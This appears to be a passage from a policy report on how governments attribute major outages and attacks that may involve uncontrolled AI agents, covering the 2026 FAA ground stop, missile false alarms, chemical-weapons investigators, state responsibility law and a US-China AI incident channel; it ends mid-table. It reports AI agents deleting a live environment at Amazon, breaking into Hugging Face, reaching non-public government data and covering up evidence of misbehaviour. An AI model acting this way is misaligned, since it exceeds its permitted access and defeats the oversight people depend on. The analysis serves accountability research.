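At about 3:30 pm Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft flying between American airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide at 3:54 pm. At 5 pm the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said there was "no indication" of a threat to the country but that the government was still looking for a cause, according to ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026). Flights resumed at 8:15 pm.

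Mullin spoke about an hour and a half after the trouble began, before investigators had much time to find signs of an intrusion. Ma (2026), in *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*, reports that the White House activated its Situation Room, and that the FBI director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a conference call because they feared a foreign cyberattack.

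By Saturday the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said everyone had concluded it was "not a cyber issue". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave two reasons. Officials had seen no online chatter about a hack, and the network had recovered once the FAA isolated the place where the trouble started. The recovery is much stronger evidence than the lack of chatter, although an intruder could also have worked through that site. The lack of chatter counts against human hackers, but it would do almost nothing to rule out an uncontrolled AI agent.

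Explaining the failure took longer. The FAA found that its equipment had been receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It traced them to a radar site in Texas and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris did not publish an explanation until 30 November, 17 days after the grounding. The company blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's manufacturer had already said that its device worked as the installer had configured it.

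On 2 December Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and that monitoring of the network had been inadequate. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company, including for "potential misrepresentations" about testing. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed over its test logs. Nineteen days after the grounding, nobody involved was claiming there had been an attack, but they still disagreed about whose mistake it was.

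### The other outages that week

The grounding caused more alarm because so much else was failing. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press account, list these failures among others:

| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | Hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
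| 13 | FAA | Air traffic communications | Malfunction in its network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which ran late | Software bug |
| 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | Internal update |
| 17 | NSA | Internal classified network | Routine maintenance |

The date of the first failure is uncertain. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) puts the start of Microsoft's outage on 12 November. Microsoft's preliminary report blamed a combination of a defect dating from July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14% of its capacity being unavailable for an unrelated reason. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding.

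Many people suspected a common cause, and some suspected AI. Mullin encouraged this by saying on television that AI might have been responsible, citing conversations with unnamed technology executives. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that these remarks and Duffy's changing explanations undercut the government's attempts to reassure the public. On 18 November Mullin told a congressional committee that he was "98 percent confident" that adversaries had not hacked the systems. At the same hearing, the FBI's deputy director said there was no sign of malicious activity in any of the incidents, but that the bureau would keep working to be "120 percent sure".

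Most of these statements were about hostile people and governments. On 17 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there was "zero evidence" that hackers, criminals, another state or "a malign actor of any kind" was involved, according to ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). An AI agent that broke something while carrying out a harmless instruction would not clearly fit any of those descriptions. Microsoft was more specific, with one of its executives saying on 13 November that neither a cyberattack nor "AI tooling" had caused its outage. The other organisations' explanations make an AI agent's involvement unlikely, but readers had to infer that.

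AI probably played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. On the day of the outage, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart properly after this patching. In *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, Matishak (2026) cites a source who said Clayton was right about PHP, but also reports that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the particular flaw. The NSA's network was mostly back to normal by 20 November.

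Even if AI found the flaw, saying that it took down the NSA's network would be misleading, because people decided to install the repair, and leaving the flaw open would also have been risky. The patching explanation fits the NSA outage much better than those at Microsoft and the FAA. Microsoft's defect was already four months old, and the FAA's trouble began with work on a router.

Nobody has checked these explanations together. Hanson reports that no federal agency has published an account of the whole series, and that the government's board for reviewing major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. The organisations mostly investigated themselves. Their explanations may well be right, but a week of accidents did not mean attacks had stopped. On 24 November a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system,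 and it was not clear who was responsible.

### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, people at Amazon knew almost at once that one of the company's AI tools was involved in a failure, but they disagreed about whether the tool had caused it.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had let its AI coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the agent decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other programming tool. It also stressed that the outage was small, affecting only a service that customers use to track their spending, in one region.

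Both accounts can be true, because the outage would not have happened if the agent had not chosen to delete the environment, or if permissions had been narrower. Amazon's reply addresses who was at fault but does not settle whether the agent chose the damaging action, and the newspaper's account suggests that it did. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the explanation about permissions. But it said it had since required a second person to review access to live systems, which makes sense if permissions were the main weakness.

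The dispute did little harm because the outage was minor. After a disaster, a developer and a government could agree on every line of an agent's transcript and still disagree about whether AI caused it.

### Does admitting a mistake speed up the answer?

Explanations in these cases came fastest when the organisation responsible recognised its own mistake and said so.

| Event | Attack discounted | Failure explained |
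|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 5½ hours, by the company | 5½ hours in outline, 18 days in full |
| AT&T, 2024 | Same day, by the company | Same day in outline, 5 months by the regulator |
| NSA, 2026 | Same day, by the government | Same day in outline |
| Grounding of US flights, 2026 | 1½ hours provisionally, 1 day more firmly | 17 days by the contractor, still disputed after 19 |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 1 day provisionally, by the grid operator | 50 days by the government, with blame disputed |
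| Flash Crash, 2010 | 12 days provisionally, by regulators | 147 days, with a further culprit charged after almost 5 years |

The pattern is weaker for discounting an attack, which the government did on the day of the grounding, when L3Harris had admitted nothing. Admissions may also be less useful than the table suggests, because simple failures are easier to recognise and therefore easier to admit. CrowdStrike, for example, had just sent out an update, and the computers that received it crashed. No single company in Spain could see the whole chain of events on the grid, so an admission from any one of them would have explained only part of the blackout.

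An organisation also can't admit what it has not recognised. The fund company in the Flash Crash did not think its selling had caused the disruption, and OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A prompt admission also needs some checking, since a company might confess to a small mistake before anyone finds a larger one. Still, a developer that quickly admits its system was responsible can save investigators weeks.

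### Missile warnings

The crews who watch for nuclear missiles can't wait for someone to admit what happened. A missile fired from the other side's territory takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes perhaps ten minutes, so leaders would have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. There have been several false alarms.

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false. The cause was simulated attack data that had got into the live warning computer.

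On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before he had proof. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars could have confirmed an attack only once the missiles came over the horizon, and they detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

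On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators raised the alarm over a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. On radar, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, although experts disagree about how close he came to using it. Within minutes, continued tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

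A second, independent warning system can make it much easier to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that a real attack happens on one day in 100,000. Only about 1% of its alarms are then real. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm that day, the probability of an attack rises to about 91%. If it doesn't, there is no attack, because the second system never misses one.

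The calculation fails if both systems depend on the same data. In 1979 screens at several command posts showed the same false attack at the same time, but they drew on the same faulty computer, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Reports from a dozen utilities in the blackout could mislead ministers in the same way if they all used the same company's monitoring software.

Missile crews could also find out whether an alarm was false by waiting half an hour, because the missiles would either arrive or not. Waiting would help those ministers less, because people would already be dying in the blackout and the delay would not by itself reveal why.

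## When would other states accept a finding?

Even if ministers facing the blackout eventually rule out an accident and become fairly sure whose AI agent caused it, they would still need other governments to believe them. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted China as a partner against an uncontrolled agent, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to close data centres at America's request if they thought the Americans were lying about the agent's existence. A government accusing a rival state would need allies to join it in sanctions and would want neutral countries not to interfere.

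### Why a correct finding may not be believed

The accusing government usually has something to gain, such as weakening a rival, hiding its own mistakes or protecting a domestic AI company. Its best evidence is often secret, because publishing an intercepted conversation would reveal which line is tapped. The accused state controls many of the records that could settle the matter. If China were innocent of the blackout, the logs that proved it might be on Chinese machines, and foreign inspectors who read them would also see a lot of unrelated information. Innocent states therefore refuse access too, so a refusal is only weak evidence of guilt.

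American claims about Iraqi weapons are the best-known case of lost credibility. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for producing germs. He said "solid sources" supported every statement. The laboratory claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, known as Curveball, who later admitted making it up. The United States and its allies invaded the following month, and American search teams found no stockpiles.

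US intelligence had expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, so the failure also made agencies' statements of confidence less credible. International inspectors did better on at least one question. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

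The damage was still evident in August 2013, when the British parliament voted against military action after the sarin attack at Ghouta. The prime minister, David Cameron, conceded that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. In February 2022 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned the Security Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and acknowledged that some listeners would remember earlier intelligence that had proved wrong. His warning was right, but even France, a close ally with its own intelligence services, had not accepted it. The head of the French armed forces later said that French intelligence had considered an invasion unlikely.

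Russia invaded a week after Blinken's speech, which settled the argument. Nothing similar would confirm an accusation about a blackout that had already happened.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the accuser's reputation matters. Suppose a neutral government thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular state caused the blackout, and that the accuser would name that state 90% of the time if the state were guilty. If the accuser would also name it 30% of the time if it were innocent, through error or self-interest, the accusation raises the probability of guilt only to 56%. If that false accusation rate is 3%, the probability rises to 93%. An accuser can build a reputation for accuracy over time, or it can ask someone with less to gain to investigate.

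### The chemical-weapons investigators

After chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, states turned to international investigators. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, first sent a Fact-Finding Mission that could establish whether they had been used but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN body could name culprits, and did so for six attacks, but in 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to shut it down (Al-Bab, 2020). OPCW members then voted 82 to 24, in June 2018, to let the organisation itself name culprits (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

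The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It can investigate an attack in Syria only if the Fact-Finding Mission has found that someone used or probably used a chemical weapon, and the joint body had not reached a conclusion about the attack. The team tries to identify the people, groups and governments directly or indirectly involved. It is not a court, so it cannot convict anyone or declare that a state broke the treaty. It names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds", which it describes as the usual standard for international fact-finding.

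OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) lists staff from 13 countries, covering every regional group in the organisation. None came from a permanent member of the Security Council. The team has published five reports:

| Attack | Date of report | Time from attack to report | Culprit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24–30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 3 years | Syrian air force |
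| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | Syrian air force |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months | Syrian air force |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months | Syrian air force |

Most of the delay in the Kafr Zeita case came before the team started. More than five years passed before the Fact-Finding Mission reported, and another two before the team took up the case in March 2024. The team's investigation then lasted 21 months. The team had produced its first report within ten months of starting work, according to the dates in *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* (Masterson, 2020). So a permanent team with immediate access could probably save years, but it would still be far too slow for decisions on the first day of a catastrophe.

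The Kafr Zeita investigation shows how much evidence investigators could examine in that time. OPCW (2026) concluded that a military helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine near a hospital, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name and affecting dozens more. The investigators reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and outside experts simulated more than 40,000 paths the cylinder might have taken to where it came to rest.

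The investigators also tested the theory that someone had staged the attack to discredit the Syrian government, either by releasing a real chemical and planting an old cylinder or by having civilians pretend to be ill for the cameras when no chemical had been used. They considered whether a rogue unit had acted without orders. An AI investigation would need to take false flags and uncontrolled agents just as seriously, because the accused would certainly raise both possibilities.

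The team has no power to demand evidence. Gulf Times reported that Syria refused to recognise the team or issue visas to its members. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated with the team for the first time, offering full access and handing over documents. By then the investigators thought a visit to the site would probably reveal little more about the culprit.

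### Who accepted the findings?

Syria's former government dismissed the Saraqib finding as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Russia objected to the team's existence, regardless of its findings. Its representative at the OPCW argued in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2019) that assigning blame went beyond the treaty and belonged exclusively to the Security Council. The Russian Federation (2022) later complained that voluntary contributions from Western-aligned states paid for most of the team's activities.

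Russia also refused to let the team see confidential information. One reason it gave was that OPCW staff, without the consent of the organisation's governing bodies, had signed an agreement with an outside body on handling such information (Russian Federation, 2019).

The legal objection is worth considering, because the treaty does not expressly create a team to assign blame and fewer than half of the organisation's members voted for one. The team's supporters rely on the members' general power to oversee the treaty and review compliance with it. But Russia's alternative is the Security Council, where it could veto any finding it disliked, as it had vetoed the joint body. The complaint about money would be easier to fix, since an investigating body for AI incidents could charge every member a fixed share.

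Better evidence did not change Russia's position. After the new Syrian authorities began cooperating, Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations said their cooperation did not make the team legitimate. The EU accepted the Kafr Zeita finding in EEAS's *Syria* (2026), and a group of governments did so in the French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026). Most of these governments had already blamed the Syrian leadership for chemical attacks. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, argues that chemicals and bombs recovered since then strengthen the case for the earlier attributions.

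Governments that have not taken sides may be easier to persuade. In April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, with 34 abstaining. Nine fewer members voted against than in a 2018 vote, but that vote was on a different question, so the drop is only a hint that the reports had changed minds. An investigative body that cannot convince the accused may still be worth having if it convinces uncommitted governments.

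### A body without governments

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND report by John Davis and colleagues, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium with no government members. Technical experts from companies and universities, along with specialists in law and policy, would investigate major cyberattacks at the victims' request and publish their findings for others to examine. Excluding governments would prevent any of them from vetoing a finding and make political bias less likely.

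The Olympic Destroyer case offers some support for this, because private researchers exposed the false flag and published technical details that others could check without having to trust an intelligence agency.

But naming the culprit took American intelligence, with sources that a consortium would not have. Governments could choose which secret evidence to give it, and its experts would have to take the rest on trust. The consortium would have no power to compel a company or a state to cooperate. States could also doubt its neutrality, since many of the largest security companies are American and sell to governments. Microsoft, whose software is a frequent target of attacks, paid for the RAND study. Governments also like to decide for themselves when to accuse someone, as the delay over WannaCry shows. Nobody has set up the consortium in the form RAND proposed.

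The idea of a consortium might suit AI incidents slightly better, because the most useful records are often a developer's logs rather than an intelligence agency's intercepts. But a consortium that relied on AI developers would include companies under suspicion.

### METR's call for independent investigations

According to the list in METR's *Updates*, METR published its own proposal on 28 July 2026, before it began investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their users or developers, and to investigate the worst ones thoroughly. METR wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them in depth. It had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in a report that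 May.

Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would ask whether the agents had deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the models' training, and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. For this, METR asks that outsiders be able to:

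- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents, using AI to classify them
- for the deepest investigations, test the effect of removing parts of the training data

METR did not get all of this at OpenAI. It could not query the main model in the intrusion, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and withheld even from its own researchers. One reader also objected that the report could not be called independent because OpenAI had the right to redact it. Later arrangements may be better. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as employees to some internal systems for safety reviews.

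METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. Much of its proposal concerns why an agent misbehaved, but after a catastrophe other governments would first ask whose agent it was. Answering that requires fewer of these permissions.

Other states would also ask who was checking. METR is an American organisation, and a rival government might regard its examination of an American company as a domestic matter. Investigators from several countries, with the same access, would be more convincing but harder for a developer to accept, because they would be reading its trade secrets. Any investigators would struggle to establish that the records were complete. In October METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical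 security equipment.

### When is an AI agent's conduct a state's own?

Governments that agree on the facts may still disagree about the law. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible when conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles don't require the state to have intended the harm, though the obligation it broke might.

The rules described earlier for deciding which conduct counts assume that people are acting, so lawyers have to decide whose conduct they are judging when an AI agent acts by itself.

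Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI creates no new gap in state responsibility. In the paper's example, an automated weapon guards an army base during a war. Villagers who are fleeing an attack approach the base after dark. They carry machetes for protection and do not heed the warnings, and the weapon's sensors identify them as a threat.

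In one version, human sentries agree and the commander gives the order to fire. Pacholska thinks that if the commander took every feasible precaution, this honest and reasonable mistake breaks no rule, so the state is not responsible. In the other version, the weapon fires without human approval. The commander has broken the law by using a weapon that did not properly verify its targets, and the state is responsible for that violation. Oddly, the state escapes responsibility only where a person made the final decision. Pacholska concludes that this gap in responsibility comes from how the laws of war treat mistakes, and would exist without AI.

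Other scholars are less sure. Jaemin Lee thinks the question is unsettled until lawyers decide what kind of thing an AI system is, because a sufficiently autonomous one might escape its creator's or owner's control. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, treats human conduct as essential and asks whether it contributed to the harm. Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), takes Boutin's view to mean that a state would not be responsible when a fully autonomous system went beyond its mandate. He objects that the articles do not make responsibility depend on causation.

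The two may be closer than that suggests, because Boutin also treats earlier decisions to develop, buy or deploy a system as relevant human conduct. A state could rarely claim that nobody made those decisions.

Pacholska suggests another route, which is to treat a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, in the legal sense of someone through whom the state acts. The state would then be responsible without anyone having to blame a commander who had followed every procedure. Pacholska admits that this would change the law, and Gupta finds no basis for it in the existing articles.

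These disagreements would hardly matter if a state's military deliberately used an AI agent to cause the blackout, because officials would have chosen the attack. They would matter more if the military had sent the agent to spy and it had unexpectedly shut down the grid. Pacholska's argument works because the laws of war require commanders to verify their targets. In peacetime, it is less clear which rule an official breaks by launching a carefully tested spying agent, so the accused state might admit the agent was its own and still deny responsibility for the blackout.

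### A private company's uncontrolled agent

A private company's uncontrolled agent is an even harder case, because its actions do not normally count as the state's own. The victim would instead have to accuse the state of failing to prevent harm from its territory.

States must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights, a duty that comes largely from the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in April 1949 it held Albania responsible because the Albanian authorities must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. By analogy, a government that knew about a dangerous agent and warned nobody might be answerable for the harm even if investigators never found the operator.

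It would be hard to prove what a government knew. In early July 2026 some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs that the company's agents were misbehaving, but nothing suggests that the US government had. If those agents had attacked a foreign power grid, the victim could hardly have accused the government of knowingly allowing it. Many lawyers think a state can be held responsible if it should have known, which gives governments a reason to require companies to report incidents. If only actual knowledge counts, a government might be legally safer if it didn't ask for those reports.

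The duty also requires only that a state make an effort. Gupta points out that a state could plead that it had done its best, that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque model would do, or that events were beyond its control. It would probably have to show at least that it regulated the activity. The traditional rule on cross-border harm covers physical consequences, so it fits a blackout that stops water pumps better than a theft of data. France and Japan accept that a binding duty of this kind applies to cyber operations, while Britain and Israel have expressed doubts.

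A finding of poor supervision may be easier for the accused to accept, because a government can admit a mistake, share the company's logs and help to stop the agent without admitting to an attack. It might still hesitate, because an admission could expose it to claims for compensation.

### How much proof is enough?

States have not agreed how strong the evidence must be. The chemical-weapons investigators need reasonable grounds to attribute an attack. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity such as genocide. An attribution could therefore satisfy an international investigating team and later fail in court. Governments acting on their own do not have to satisfy a court before they act.

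A dispute between Iran and the United States shows how strong the evidence may have to be to satisfy the International Court of Justice. In April 1988 an American frigate struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched those of Iranian mines, and within four days it attacked Iranian oil platforms. Iran took the case to the court, which ruled in 2003 that the evidence of Iranian responsibility for the mine was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It did not accept that the attacks were self-defence.

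A mine's serial number, like an AI model's name, may identify the maker with near certainty, but someone else could have laid the mine or used the model. Iraq was also laying mines during the Iran-Iraq War.

The Corfu Channel judgment gives victims some help when the accused state holds the evidence. The court said that a foreign victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence because a state has exclusive control over its territory. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A victim of the blackout might try this argument if a government refused to release a data centre's logs. The argument would be weaker than it was against Albania, because a customer in another country could have been using those machines without the government's knowledge.

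### Retaliating against the wrong state

The UN Charter permits a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". On a literal reading, a mistaken response is unlawful however carefully the government checked, because either there was no attack or another state carried it out. On a more forgiving reading, a government does not break the law if its mistake was honest and reasonable.

States faced this question after the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter aircraft. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. The United States later paid compensation without admitting liability. Pacholska observes that states often make such payments after obvious violations too, so the payment does not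 show that the attack was lawful.

The lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively supports the forgiving reading for defensive reactions made with no time to deliberate. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which experts wrote at the invitation of the CCDCOE, also judges a decision by what the government could reasonably have known at the time.

Even on that reading, a mistake about the blackout would be difficult to excuse. The crew of the *Vincennes* had only minutes to decide, whereas ministers deciding whether to bomb another country a day after a power cut would have had time to look for better evidence. In the earlier example, they would also have put the probability that any state-run agent was responsible at only 44%. They would have a better argument if the attack were continuing and deaths were doubling every few hours, but only if bombing that country could stop it.

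If an automated defence retaliated by itself, nobody would be weighing the evidence when it fired. The state using it would have to take reasonable care beforehand, when deciding what the system may attack and testing how it responds to forged signals. States have not agreed how much testing is enough. A country hit by mistake would probably favour the literal reading of the Charter, and might claim a right to defend itself in turn.

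## What reporting and verification channels exist?

A government that suspects a foreign AI agent can ask questions before it accuses anyone. Players in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China for that reason, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a similar one. Governments also have older channels for missile launches, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks. All of these carry notifications, which give one government's account of what happened. It is much rarer for them to provide verification, which means checking that account against evidence that government does not fully control.

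### The US-China channel for AI incidents

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House included the alert system in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included it the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

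China's State Council published the same wording as the ministry. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages together, and they differ slightly:

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | The countries "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
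| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. This probably doesn't matter much, but if American officials ever took the term to mean only the most advanced models, the two governments could disagree about whether an incident counted.

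In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the talks as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the channel as a way for either nation to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models.

If "its models" means the sender's own models, a government could send an alert through the channel only after it knew that a model from its own country was involved. OpenAI took 11 days from the first recorded action to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and until then Washington would have had nothing to report. In the first hours of the blackout, it would be more useful for the victims to ask every government with advanced AI developers whether the agent might be theirs. The channel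 may well allow such questions, but neither government has said so.

They have also not published:

- which incidents require an alert
- who staffs the channel, and whether someone is on duty at night
- how quickly the other side must reply
- what evidence an alert should contain
- what either government should do after receiving one

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that most of these gaps were still open on 17 November. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

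An incident from June 2026 shows why the missing definitions matter. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have been an obvious candidate for an alert, although OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

The other incident was more dangerous but fits the description less well. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because an intelligence report, relying on a chatbot's error, wrongly suggested that the ship was carrying materials for nuclear weapons. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report again.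 No AI agent had escaped or attacked anything, and the Americans had no reason to suspect an AI incident as long as they believed the report.

### Did the November talks take place?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements, but his reported remarks did not mention the incident channel.

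Apparently no one has publicly confirmed that the officials held their dialogue in November or that the channel works. The leaders may return to the subject in mid-December, when they are due to meet again in Miami.

A channel that depends on particular officials can disappear when they leave. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two governments went more than two years after the Geneva meeting without official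 talks on AI.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

The Washington-Moscow hotline, the most famous crisis line, was set up much faster. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took almost twelve hours to reach Washington. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and its annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit, the teleprinters and the encryption equipment. The line was working by 30 August, 71 days later. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since the White House announced the AI channel. As far as the public knows, that channel still consists of one sentence in each government's statement.

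The hotline carried text, because leaders feared that a spoken conversation would lead to mistranslations and hasty replies. Operators tested it every hour.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. Johnson could do this within hours because he was reporting what his own forces were doing. A government with an uncontrolled AI agent on its networks would know much less about what the agent would do next.

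The hotline could also carry a false account. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, though Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government. Carter said publicly that Brezhnev had not told the truth, but he knew that from other sources, since the hotline gave him no way to check.

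### Risk reduction centres and unanswered calls

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals so that leaders wouldn't have to handle every routine message themselves. Staff work around the clock and use set formats to exchange notifications, such as advance notice of missile tests. In 1995, a similar notice about a Norwegian research rocket failed to reach the Russian radar crew. Under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, the centres handled more than 25,000 notifications.

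In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for cyber incidents as well. On 31 October 2016 the United States used this channel to warn Russia about its interference in the US presidential election. The channel worked as designed, but the warning had little effect. Russia reportedly acknowledged the message but gave a noncommittal answer.

American calls to China have sometimes gone unanswered. The two countries have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence line since 2008.

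| Date | Event | What happened to the call |
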